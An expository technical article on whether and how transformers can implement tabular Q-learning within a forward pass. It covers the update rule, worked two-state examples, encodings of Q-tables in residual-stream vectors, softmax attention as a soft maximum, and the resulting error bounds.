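# Can transformers implement tabular Q-learning in their forward pass?

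## Q-learning, transformers, and what it means for one to implement the other

Q-learning is an algorithm for learning, by trial and error, which action to take in each situation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The tabular version keeps a table with one number for every pair of situation and action. Each number estimates the long-run reward for taking that action in that situation, and the algorithm updates one entry after each step of experience. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives a detailed proof that the table converges to the right values.

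The transformer is a neural network architecture that dates from 2017, and most large language models use it. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and each forward pass runs an input through all the layers to produce an output. This seems to conflict with Q-learning, which changes its stored numbers after every step. A transformer that carries out Q-learning must therefore store those changing numbers outside its weights. Several papers, most of them from 2026, specify where and give explicit weights that carry out the rest of the algorithm.

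### The Q-learning update

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a rule for moving between states. An agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on s and a, not on anything that happened earlier. The agent does not know these probabilities.

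The agent's aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward k steps away has weight γ^k, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. For each state s and action a, the Q-table stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The action with the highest current entry in a state is called the greedy action there. If the entries were exact, the agent would act optimally by always taking the greedy action.

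After each transition from s to s′, Q-learning changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, ·), adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as the table currently estimates it. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old entry, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Learning partly from the table's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. Early estimates are poor, which makes early targets poor too, but both improve as repeated updates carry the observed rewards back to the entries for earlier states, and the agent never needs a model of the environment.

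Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes used for each entry must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The values must also be stored in a look-up table; Watkins had already found that other representations may fail to converge correctly. The transformer constructions all build a constant step size α into their weights, which violates the step-size condition. They reproduce the Q-learning update, but the convergence theorem does not automatically apply to them.

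The agent cannot always act greedily because it must try everything. The standard solution is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. The policy it follows therefore differs from the greedy policy whose value it is trying to learn. Q-learning is called off-policy because its target takes the maximum over next actions, whether or not the agent then chooses the best one.

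SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy, meaning its target uses the value of the action the agent takes next. In an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, reproduced in McGill University's *Lecture 12* (2026), an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per move and −100 for a fall. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, but sometimes falls off because of its random moves. SARSA accounts for those moves and settles on a longer, safer path. It collects more reward during learning, although Q-learning has the better estimate of the optimal policy. Q-learning is harder to build into a transformer because its update must find the largest value among all the next actions, while a SARSA update needs only the value of the one taken.

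### A two-state example

A small example has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. The step size α is 0.5, the discount γ is 0.9, and all rewards are between −1 and 1. During learning, the agent takes a1 in s1, receives a reward of 1 and moves to s2. The table below shows the Q-values before and after the update.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s1, a1) | 1 | 2.8 |
| Q(s1, a2) | 0 | 0 |
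| Q(s2, a1) | 2 | 2 |
| Q(s2, a2) | 4 | 4 |

The best entry in s2 is 4, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The old entry is 1, so the gap is 3.6, and adding half of it gives a new entry of 2.8. SARSA would have given the same result if the agent's next action had been a2. If the agent had explored and taken a1 instead, SARSA's target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the new entry would have been 1.9.

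The agent now takes a2 in s2, receives no reward, and returns to s1. The largest entry in s1 is the one that just changed, so the target is 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 and Q(s2, a2) falls from 4 to 3.26. With the table before that change, the target would have been 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the new entry 2.45. The order of updates matters because each one starts from the result of the one before.

Because rewards are bounded, the table's entries are too. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the table starts at zero, no entry ever exceeds Rmax/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where Rmax is the largest possible reward. In the example, this bound is 1/0.1 = 10. If all entries are at most 10, then a target is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target, so it cannot exceed 10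 either. The paper's construction relies on this bound because the part of the network that does the arithmetic works only for numbers below a known size.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model but here can stand for states, actions, rewards and markers. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. These sums are the initial values of the residual stream, which holds one vector per position. Each layer adds its output to these vectors rather than overwriting them, so information from the start of the pass remains available unless a later layer cancels it, and different parts of a vector can store different information.

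Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j have an inner product, which is the score of j for i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total:

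output at i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, with w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

If a head attends to only two positions, with scores of 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the head returns mostly the second position's value. A layer can have several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In the causal transformers that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

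Some of the theory uses *linear attention*, a simplified version in which the scores themselves are the weights, without exponentials or normalisation by their sum. This makes the algebra tractable and suits updates that consist of sums and products. It does not suit a maximum, so the choice between linear and softmax attention has to be reconsidered when moving from SARSA or plain policy evaluation to Q-learning, whose update takes a maximum.

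After attention, a standard transformer layer applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The network multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each component, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The third step, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), makes the network nonlinear. With suitable constants, a pair of ReLU units can output a number unchanged or replace it with zero, depending on whether a second input is 0 or 1. The feed-forward network can then combine the numbers that attention fetches.

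The residual stream lasts for only one forward pass, so the next pass starts with just the network's fixed weights and its input. To keep a Q-table from one pass to the next, the input must therefore include either the table itself or a record from which the network can recompute it.

### Why researchers suspected an algorithm in the forward pass

Interest in such constructions grew out of a puzzling observation about in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model with fixed weights improves at a new task by using the experience in its input. A typical system trains on many tasks and then faces a new one, and its input grows with each action, observation and reward. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes the experiment by Michael Laskin and colleagues that gave the phenomenon its name. The tasks were bandit problems,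 in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown payoffs. The agent did better as its context got longer, even though the best arms in the test problems were the opposite of those in training.

Memory of the training tasks cannot produce that result, since it would point to the wrong arms. Wang and colleagues write that the "only plausible explanation" seems to be some reinforcement learning process inside the forward pass. There was a precedent in supervised learning, where the input contains examples with their correct answers. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) treats it as fairly well settled that trained transformers can run variants of gradient descent, or solve a least-squares problem, on the examples in their context.

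How surprising it is for a network to behave like a reinforcement learning algorithm depends on its training. In algorithm distillation, a network learns to imitate recorded runs of an existing learning algorithm, so it ought to behave like one. Wang and colleagues find this behavior more remarkable in networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose good actions or predict values accurately, without data from another learning algorithm. Such results go back at least to 2016, when two groups obtained them with recurrent networks.

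The inference supports the claim that something in the forward pass uses the rewards in the context, but it doesn't establish that the transformer implements Q-learning. In a bandit problem, there is no next state that depends on the action, so there is nothing to bootstrap from. A running average of each arm's payoffs, plus some exploration, would also improve with experience. Identifying which procedure the forward pass follows requires a definition of what it means to follow one.

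### A definition of exact implementation

Anand and colleagues describe any step-by-step learner by its memory z and two maps. For tabular Q-learning, z is the Q-table. The prediction map G takes the memory and the current input x and returns a prediction or an action. In Q-learning, it looks up the current state and returns the greedy action. The update map U takes the memory, the input and the feedback ξ (the action actually taken, the reward and the next state) and returns the new memory. For Q-learning, U is the update rule above.

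The transformer has two corresponding maps, G_θ and U_θ, where θ stands for its fixed weights. It does not store the table as a table, so the definition also needs an encoding Φ, which translates each possible memory of the learner into vectors that the network can take as input. The network implements the learner exactly if, for every memory, input and feedback,

G_θ(Φ(z), x) = G(z, x)

U_θ(Φ(z), x, ξ) = Φ(U(z, x, ξ))

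In words, the network's prediction from the encoded memory equals the learner's prediction from the memory itself, and the network's updated vectors are the encoding of the learner's updated memory. If the network starts with the encoding of the learner's initial memory, then by induction the two agree after any number of steps.

In the two-state example, Φ might turn the table into one vector per action, (1, 2) for a1 and (0, 4) for a2, where the first entry is the action's value in s1 and the second is its value in s2. The first equation requires the network to output a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. The second requires the vectors to be (2.8, 2) and (0, 4) after the transition from s1.

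The second equation is the more demanding one. Exact implementation requires the network's stored numbers, as well as its behaviour, to match Q-learning's. If a network writes 2.5 where Q-learning writes 2.8, its greedy actions are still a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, so its choices don't reveal the error. But the next time the agent returns from s2 to s1, the target will be 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 instead of 2.52, and the error will spread to a second entry.

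The definition doesn't cover exploration or the work done outside the network, such as putting each new transition into the input in the right format. The construction by Anand and colleagues performs the correct update for whatever action the agent took, and that action can come from an ε-greedy rule or some other source. Their equations are exact only in the limit where the attention weight on the wrong positions goes to zero, because ordinary softmax attention always leaves a little weight there.

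### One update per pass, one per layer, or a whole history at once

The claim that a transformer implements a reinforcement learning algorithm has different meanings in different papers. The definition fits most directly where each forward pass performs one update and its result becomes input to the next pass. Anand and colleagues store the Q-table in continuous vectors, one for each action, that are fed back as part of the next input. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, put a parameter vector w into the input with a short window of transitions, and the network outputs an updated w. In the tabular case, each component of w is one entry of the Q-table. Their update averages the corrections from all the transitions in the window, each computed from the same old w, so a window of two transitions does not give the same result as two successive updates.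 Liang and Lai use the same arrangement for SARSA. In all three papers, a single pass performs at most one update, and learning takes place over many passes.

It is also possible to put one update in each layer. Wang and colleagues build on a proof, by an earlier team that included two of them, that a linear-attention transformer with suitable weights performs temporal-difference (TD) learning in this way. TD learning of the kind they study estimates the value of states under a fixed policy, by bootstrapping but without a maximum over actions. The network receives a set of transitions and a state whose value it should predict. Starting from w = 0, every layer computes

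w ← w + Σ_i (r_i + γ w · φ(s′_i) − w · φ(s_i)) φ(s_i)

where φ(s) is a vector that describes state s and the sum runs over all the transitions in the context. A network with L layers makes L rounds of corrections. It goes over the same data in each round, whereas Q-learning in its original form uses each transition once and moves on. Nothing needs to persist after the pass, but the depth of the network caps the number of rounds.

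In other work, such as *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), the transformer reads the task history so far and the current state in a single pass, and a linear map turns its last output vector into one Q-value per action. After the agent acts, the new transition joins the history, and the next pass starts over from the longer history. The history therefore serves as the memory. This does not fit the definition above as it stands, because different histories can lead to the same Q-table, and Φ would have to assign several histories to one table. The definition could instead ask for a map from histories to tables.

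As that repair shows, this arrangement requires much more of a single pass. To agree with tabular Q-learning, the pass would have to reproduce every correction since the beginning, in order. In the example, it would have to compute 3.26 for Q(s2, a2), not 2.45, so it would have to work out the first correction before starting the second. A network that outputs good Q-values may not do this. It could, for instance, estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the record and compute the values from those.

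Anand and colleagues note that storing T interactions takes memory proportional to T, and that rereading the whole record at every step takes total work proportional to T². A fixed-size table needs constant memory and total work proportional to T. This is a reason to carry the table along when episodes are long, but it isn't evidence that existing models, which mostly receive transcripts, do so.

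### Whether weights exist, whether training finds them, and whether they explain anything

A construction is an explicit choice of weights together with a proof of what the network computes with them. It shows that suitable weights exist, which is useful because one could reasonably have doubted that two layers of attention could compare actions, bootstrap and correct a single table entry. But it only establishes what the architecture can compute. Someone who sets the weights by hand can use any arrangement that works, even one that training would be unlikely to find. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier set of constructions for other decision-making algorithms on these grounds, calling them "overly complicated" and seeing no evidence that a network could learn them.

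Whether training finds the weights is therefore a separate question. Liang and Lai frame their paper by asking whether a transformer block can implement standard algorithms and also "be trained to implement" them. Earlier work on TD learning gave a partial answer by showing that the right weights belong to an *invariant set*, meaning that if training ever enters the set, it stays there in expectation. Wang and colleagues, like Liang and Lai, point out that this leaves open whether training reaches the set. Anand and colleagues train small networks and compare them with Q-learning, but leave for future work the theoretical question of whether gradient-based training produces their implementations.

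The training objective also matters. Mo and colleagues train their network to match the output of a slightly softened Q-learning update, and Liang and Lai do the same with SARSA. If the constructed weights emerge, gradient descent has found a way to compute a function that the researchers chose in advance. Finding Q-learning in a network trained only to collect reward would be a stronger result, because the update would not have been part of the training signal.

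The strongest claim is that a construction explains what some trained model does when it improves from experience in its context. The other two results do not imply this, because a model can be capable of holding a circuit, and training can produce that circuit in a small network of the right shape, while the model in question does something else. Matching behaviour does not establish the claim either. After the first transition in the two-state example, Q-learning has 2.8 for Q(s1, a1), and SARSA has 1.9 if the agent explores next. Both have 0 for the other action in s1, so both recommend a1. To tell the two algorithms apart, a researcher would have to find tasks on which they choose differently, or find the stored values inside the network and check that changing them changes what the model does.

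## One vocabulary for states and actions, and a Q-table held in vectors

A transformer computes with vectors, so a construction of Q-learning must first specify which vectors represent the states, the actions and the Q-table. This choice determines much of what the attention heads have to do, and Anand and colleagues choose an encoding that keeps that work simple. Every state and every action has its own token, and each Q-value is a coefficient on the vector of its state.

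### The tokens

A single vocabulary contains one token for each state, one for each action and six more. The first of the six marks the start of the input. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head must attend to something even when there is nothing to retrieve. It can then attend to the start marker, which contributes only zeros. Another token introduces the reward. A current-pair marker stands before the state and action the agent has just tried, and a next-state marker stands before the list of actions available in the next state. The network outputs the greedy action at the selection marker and the correction to the table at the update marker.

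The two-state example therefore needs ten tokens. When the agent takes a1 in s1, receives a reward of 1 and moves to s2, the input for that step has 15 positions: the start marker, one context slot for a1 and one for a2, the current-pair marker, s1, a1, the reward, the next-state marker, s2, a1, s2, a2, the selection marker, the greedy action a2 and the update marker. The context slots hold the Q-table and are not part of the vocabulary.

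The tokens a1, a2 and s2 each appear twice in this sequence. In one place a1 is the action just taken, and in the other it is an action available in s2. The network can't determine a token's role from its name alone, so it also needs somewhere to record the neighboring tokens.

The embeddings are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and any two different ones have an inner product of 0. The simplest choice is one-hot vectors. With ten tokens, each embedding then has ten components, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. Here u(v) denotes the embedding of token v. The inner product of a token's embedding with u(v) tests whether the token is v, giving 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. An inner product with the sum of all the action embeddings tests whether the token is any action. The query and key matrices of the construction consist largely of such tests.

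### Four blocks in every vector

Each position's vector in the residual stream has four blocks. The identity block contains the token's embedding. Two buffers of the same length provide working space. The first collects token identities from elsewhere in the sequence, and the second collects numbers. The position block contains a code for the token's position, and the codes for different positions are orthonormal. No layer writes into the identity or position blocks, so a token's identity and position stay readable throughout the pass.

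The table below shows some of these contents for the example. The last row repeats the token for the action just taken, after the first layer's attention heads have filled its buffers.

| Position | Identity block | First buffer | Second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot for a1 | empty | empty | 1 u(s1) + 2 u(s2) |
| Slot for a2 | empty | empty | 0 u(s1) + 4 u(s2) |
| State just left | u(s1) | empty | empty |
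| Reward | u(reward) | empty | 1 u(reward) |
| Action just taken | u(a1) | empty | empty |
| Action just taken, after attention | u(a1) | u(s1) + u(current-pair marker) | 1 u(s1) + 2 u(s2) |

The same embedding has a different meaning in each block. In the identity block, u(s1) means that the token is s1. In the first buffer of an action token, it means that the state before this action is s1. In the second buffer, its coefficient is a value for s1. The reward and the marker tokens have their own directions in the second buffer, so the network can store the reward and its intermediate results along them without changing the Q-values.

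The identity block and the two buffers have ten components each, and the position block has 15, for a total of 45. In general, the vector length is 3(|S| + |A| + 6) + 3|A| + 9 = 3|S| + 6|A| + 27, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

### A column of the table as a sum

Each context slot holds one column of the Q-table, with the values of a single action in every state:

slot for a = Σ_s Q(s, a) u(s)

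Anand and colleagues call such a sum a superposition. With one-hot embeddings it is just a list of the values, but the formula works for any orthonormal set. To read an entry, one takes the inner product of the slot with the state's embedding. For action a1 in state s2, this gives

u(s2) · (1 u(s1) + 2 u(s2)) = 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

because the two embeddings are orthogonal. If they overlapped, the values would contaminate each other. Take u(s1) = (1, 0) and u(s2) = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 but have an inner product of 0.6. The slot for a1 becomes (2.2, 1.6), and reading it with u(s1) returns 2.2 instead of 1, since 0.6 of the value for s2 leaks in. (Embeddings that merely point in linearly independent directions also work, provided the weights correct for the overlap.)

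The inner product takes some arranging inside a transformer. The weights cannot contain the state's name, because it changes from step to step. Two attention heads in the first layer therefore copy the names of the two preceding tokens into each action token's first buffer, and a third copies the action's column into the second buffer. The feed-forward network then combines the buffers. For each state s, let e be the coefficient of u(s) in the first buffer, which is 1 for the state in question and 0 for all others, and let x be the coefficient of u(s) in the second buffer, which is the Q-value. A pair of ReLU units computes their product:

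e x = ReLU(x − C(1 − e)) − ReLU(−x − C(1 − e))

This is exact if x lies between −C and C. Anand and colleagues set C to 2Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the example. At the token for a1 as an option in s2, the buffers contain e = 0 and x = 1 for s1, and e = 1 and x = 2 for s2. The pair of units for s1 gives ReLU(−19) − ReLU(−21) = 0, and the pair for s2 gives ReLU(2) − ReLU(−2) = 2. The sum over all states is 2, the entry the network needs. It goes into the second buffer along the next-state marker's direction, where it stays separate from the column. The operation takes two hidden units per state.

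Updating the table means adding a vector to one action's slot. For the example transition, the network's output, projected onto the state directions of the second buffer, is 1.8 u(s1). Adding this to the slot for a1 gives 2.8 u(s1) + 2 u(s2), so Q(s1, a1) rises from 1 to 2.8 and Q(s2, a1) stays the same. The output specifies the state and the size of the change, but not the action. The procedure that runs the network from step to step adds the output to the slot for the action the agent took, so a small part of the addressing happens outside the transformer.

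One could also give each state a slot and use the action embeddings as directions. But a slot per action usually keeps the input shorter, because there are usually fewer actions than states. It also puts the values that Q-learning has to compare at different positions, which suits the search for the best next action because softmax attention compares positions.

### Reserving tokens for larger tasks

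In the construction described so far, a task with three states would need a different network from a task with two. Anand and colleagues avoid this by reserving tokens for up to S_max states and A_max actions. The vocabulary then has S_max + A_max + 6 tokens, and smaller tasks leave some of them unused. A network for up to eight states and four actions has 18 tokens and vectors of length 75. The two-state example still takes 15 positions in this network, and the directions for the six missing states stay at zero in every slot.

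The same weights still work when the task has fewer actions, even though the sequence gets shorter and most tokens move. The slot for the first action is always at position 2, the slot for the second at position 3, and so on, so the head that fetches a column can find it at a fixed position. The other two heads in the first layer attend one or two places back, regardless of the sequence's length. The heads in the second layer find their targets by the names and numbers stored at each position.

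Missing actions also have to stay out of the maximum, so the input lists only the actions that exist. If it always listed four, the two missing ones would keep their initial value of zero, and in a task where all real Q-values are negative, the network would pick one of them.

Anand and colleagues tested a network of this size on every combination of two to eight states and two to four actions, and its greedy action matched that of tabular Q-learning at every step. Tasks with different numbers of states and actions can share the network, but the step size and the discount are part of its weights, so a task with a different discount needs different weights in the second layer.

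### What the shared vocabulary provides, and its limits

Because the vocabulary is the same in every task, a head can pick out all action tokens with one fixed test and make every other token attend to the start marker. The shared vocabulary also lets a head find the column for a given action. The slots have no names, but a single fixed query matrix can map the embedding of the k-th action to the code for position k + 1, where that action's slot is.

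The names have no meaning beyond that. State s1 in one task is unrelated to s1 in another, and the weights treat all state tokens alike. The table starts at zero each time, so the network starts with no knowledge of the task. When training their small networks, Anand and colleagues also shuffle the names at random in every episode, so that no name can become associated with good or bad outcomes.

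A network built for eight states has no token for a ninth, so adding a state would require constructing a larger network. It also has no tokens for continuous observations, such as a camera image or the angle of a joint. The construction assumes that another system has already sorted these into a finite set of states.

Orthonormal embeddings also make all pairs of states equally different. The embeddings of two neighbouring squares on a grid are no more similar than those of two squares at opposite corners, and visiting one square has no direct effect on the Q-values of the other. Ordinary tabular Q-learning has the same property, so the construction should reproduce it. But in large environments an agent never visits most states, so practical learning depends on generalising from similar ones, which orthonormal embeddings rule out.

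This encoding requires very large weight matrices for large environments. The vector length grows with |S| + |A|, much more slowly than the table's |S| × |A| entries, because each slot contains only one column. But a 100 by 100 grid with four actions still requires vectors of length 30,051, and one square weight matrix of that width has about 900 million entries, nearly all zero if the embeddings are one-hot. Better embeddings could remove some of the constant factors but not the dependence on |S|. With fewer dimensions than states, the state embeddings cannot be linearly independent, so some different columns of the table would produce the same slot.

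### A string of digits

The blog post *Q-Learning in RASP* takes a different approach, using a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP operations compare positions, fetch values from the ones that match and apply a function at each position separately. The program plays a game on a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent starts in one bottom corner, the goal is in the other, and a wall is between them. A string of 36 digits contains the game and the Q-table. The first six digits describe the squares, with a 2 for the agent. Six groups of four Q-values follow, one group per square, with a 4 before each group as a delimiter.

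This program has no tokens for states, so it must identify the state from the position of the digit 2 and then locate the right group of Q-values. Because all the delimiters look the same, it first adds a different large number to each, so that the delimiter for square k becomes 1,000,004 + k. It can then search for that number and read the four values behind it. Anand and colleagues' embeddings make this search unnecessary, because a state's name is the key to its entry.

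Unlike their network, the program also simulates the environment, using two further strings that list the next state and the reward for every state and action, and generates its own pseudorandom bits for exploration. But many of the offsets in the code are specific to a grid of six squares with four actions, and a string with one character per value cannot hold an entry such as 2.8. The program sets both the step size and the discount to 1, which keeps all values whole numbers.

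However, the program's update line is not the Q-learning rule. The program stores values as costs and picks the action with the lowest cost. If a move costs 1, the old entry is 2 and the best entry in the next state is 3, Q-learning with these settings replaces the 2 with 1 + 3 = 4. The posted code instead adds the cost minus the best next entry to the old value, which gives 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The post is a useful example of storing and finding a Q-table in plain text, but it doesn't show that a transformer can run Q-learning in this format, and it supplies a program, not a set of weights.

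### Features in place of names

Mo and colleagues' input describes each state-action pair by a feature vector φ(s, a) of length d instead of by names. The Q-value is the inner product w · φ(s, a), where w is the parameter vector that the network updates. If each pair has its own one-hot vector, w holds the Q-table exactly, and d equals |S| × |A|. In the two-state example, w is (1, 0, 2, 4) and the features of a1 in s2 are (0, 0, 1, 0), so the Q-value is 2.

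Each transition has its own token, which holds the features of the state-action pair just tried, the reward and a copy of w in separate blocks. Each action in the next state has a further token containing that action's features, and a final token holds w again and receives the update. Whoever prepares the input has already put the relevant features in place, so the network does not need to look up a state or find a column. A fixed attention mask restricts each transition to its own candidate actions. The network then only has to score the candidates, favour the best and compute the correction.

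The vectors have length 5d + 2. For the two-state example this is 22, less than half of the 45 that Anand and colleagues need, but the length grows with the product |S| × |A| and soon exceeds theirs. With nine states and four actions, the size in Mo and colleagues' experiments, it is 182, compared with 78 for Anand and colleagues. On the grid of 10,000 squares it would be 200,002.

Features can express similarity between state-action pairs. If the vectors for two pairs overlap, correcting the value of one also shifts the value of the other, which is how Q-learning generalises when a table would be too large. Mo and colleagues draw all the features at random for every training task, so the overlaps carry no information about which states are alike. However, the random draws prevent the network from memorising what any particular vector stands for.

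### A new code for every task

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) trains transformers to navigate grids and branching mazes, and uses the encoding with the least preparation. The input has no slots for Q-values and no list of candidate actions. Each task gives every state a new random vector of ten numbers, with similar vectors for nearby states. Each token joins the vectors for one state, the action, the next state and the reward, and the input contains a series of these tokens followed by the current state.

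To run tabular Q-learning from this input, a network would first have to identify states by comparing vectors, for example to match the state where one transition ended with the state where another began. It would then have to create its own storage for the values. The input vectors cannot serve as directions for a table the way Anand and colleagues' embeddings do, because the grid has 25 states and the largest maze has 127, but at most ten vectors of length ten can be linearly independent. Fang and Rajan's model maps its input into 512 dimensions, enough to give each state its own direction, but that first map is linear and cannot make dependent vectors independent. The later, nonlinear layers would have to create the separate directions, and do so anew in every task.

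## Choosing the greedy action with softmax attention

Unlike policy evaluation and SARSA, Q-learning needs the largest Q-value in the next state. This is awkward for a transformer because softmax attention returns a weighted average, which in general equals the maximum only in a limit.

### Why SARSA needs only linear attention

If feature vectors describe the state-action pairs, w is the parameter vector and a′ is the agent's next action, the SARSA correction for one transition is

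δ = r + γ w · φ(s′, a′) − w · φ(s, a)

and w changes by α δ φ(s, a). Liang and Lai show that a single head of linear attention can compute this. Each transition has one position, which holds φ(s, a), γ φ(s′, a′) and r, and a final position holds the number 1 and the vector w. The weights pair φ(s, a) with −w, γ φ(s′, a′) with w, and r with 1, so the score of each transition for the final position is exactly δ. With the scores as weights and α φ(s, a) as the transition's value vector, the head adds the SARSA correction to w, averaged over the transitions in the input.

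Linear attention cannot compute the maximum in Q-learning with any number of layers, because its output is always a polynomial in the inputs. The maximum is not a polynomial, since even max(x, 0) has a corner at x = 0 and polynomials are smooth.

Softmax attention can compare actions, but *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a transformer that uses it for policy evaluation instead. The softmax weights determine how much each recorded transition contributes to a value estimate, and the update contains no maximum.

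### The soft maximum

In the construction by Anand and colleagues, the first layer leaves each candidate action's Q-value for the next state at that action's position. A head in the second layer then compares the candidates. The selection marker and the update marker send it the same query, and the score of candidate a is

B + β_max Q(s′, a)

where β_max is the inverse temperature. The bonus B is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It keeps the head away from every other position, which matters when all the Q-values are negative and an irrelevant position with a score of 0 would otherwise win. In the two-state example, with β_max at 10 and the inverse temperature of the other heads at 50, B is 600. After the move to s2, where the Q-values are 2 and 4, the candidates score 620 and 640, and no other position scores more than 25.

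Each candidate's value vector contains both the action's name and its Q-value. The selection marker uses the name, and the update marker uses the Q-value. Two more heads bring the old entry and the reward to the update marker, where the feed-forward network combines them with the Q-value to compute the correction.

At finite β_max, the number that arrives at the update marker is

Σ_a π(a) Q(s′, a), with π(a) = exp(β_max Q(s′, a)) / Σ_b exp(β_max Q(s′, b))

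The softmax-weighted average of the action values is called the Boltzmann average. With values of 2 and 4 and an inverse temperature β_max of 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and the average is about 3.76. The new entry for Q(s1, a1) is then 2.69 instead of 2.8. At an inverse temperature of 10, the weight on the worse action falls to about 2 billionths, and the average is only about 4 billionths below the maximum. As β_max goes to infinity, the head attends only to the best action and the update becomes exact.

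*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) describes such operators as acting partly like a maximum and partly like an average. Another soft maximum common in reinforcement learning, the log-sum-exp, divides the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials by the inverse temperature. At an inverse temperature of 1, it gives 4.13 for the same two values. With several actions, the log-sum-exp is always greater than the true maximum, whereas the Boltzmann average never is. An attention head returns the Boltzmann average because its output is a weighted average of value vectors.

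An attention head compares any number of actions at once and returns the best one along with its value. A feed-forward network could compute the maximum exactly, since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), but both numbers would first have to be at the same position, and a larger set of actions would take several rounds of pairwise comparisons.

### How large the error can be

Suppose an action's value is x below the best. Relative to the best action, its weight is exp(−β_max x), so it lowers the average by at most x exp(−β_max x). This expression is largest at x = 1/β_max, where it equals 1/(e β_max), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up the contributions of all actions except the best gives the bound that Anand and colleagues state:

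0 ≤ max Q(s′, ·) − Σ_a π(a) Q(s′, a) ≤ (|A| − 1)/(e β_max)

For two actions, the bound is 0.37 at an inverse temperature of 1 and 0.037 at 10. The actual errors in the example are 0.24 and 4 billionths. The bound is so loose at 10 because it must hold for any gap between the two actions' values, including the worst one, which is close to 1/β_max. The error is smaller when the gap is much smaller than that, because the head averages nearly equal values, and when it is much larger, because the worse action gets almost no weight.

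*Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves a different bound, ln|A|/β_max, on the same error. This bound is weaker for up to five actions and stronger for six or more, because ln|A| grows more slowly than |A| − 1.

An error in one target enters the table and affects later targets. Anand and colleagues point out that the exact update never magnifies an existing difference between two tables, so the errors of successive steps at most add up. Discounting also limits the error in each entry to an amount that doesn't grow with the number of steps. If ε is the largest error in any single maximum, and the rest of the network is exact, no entry differs from its Q-learning value on the same sequence of transitions by more than γε/(1 − γ). For two actions and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 0.33 at an inverse temperature of 10 and 0.00033 at 10,000. Anand and colleagues measured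 errors much smaller than such worst-case bounds.

A network at low inverse temperature is better understood as running a different algorithm, with weaker guarantees. If every Q-value changes by at most 0.1, the true maximum also changes by at most 0.1, and multiplying by the discount shrinks the change further. Convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on this shrinkage. The Boltzmann average does not always shrink changes, even after discounting. At an inverse temperature of 1, changing the values from 2 and 4 to 1.9 and 4.1 raises the average by 0.119. Discounting by 0.9 reduces this to 0.107, which is still larger than the 0.1 change in each value. Asadi and Littman call the Boltzmann average "prone to misbehavior" and propose an alternative that cannot amplify differences.

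The long-run error is still limited. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) proves that Q-learning with the Boltzmann average approaches a region around the optimal Q-values, and that the region's size is proportional to the temperature. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) similarly shows that for value iteration, which updates all states using a known model of the environment, the final error is at most ln|A|/(β(1 − γ)) for a fixed inverse temperature β. Both results are consistent with the idea that a transformer with a sharp enough attention head learns nearly the right table, even though the usual proof of convergence no longer applies.

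### Exploration and the learning target

Temperature also controls exploration. Under a Boltzmann policy, the agent chooses each action with probability π(a), so it usually takes the best action but sometimes tries others. The selection marker already receives these probabilities as coefficients on the action names. If the agent sampled its action from them, lowering β_max would make it explore more. At an inverse temperature of 1, it would take the worse action in s2 about 12% of the time.

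But the same head also supplies the target, so lowering β_max for exploration changes the target's next-state value from 4 to 3.76, the expected value of the agent's next action under the Boltzmann policy. The algorithm then becomes an on-policy method, a version of SARSA that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes.

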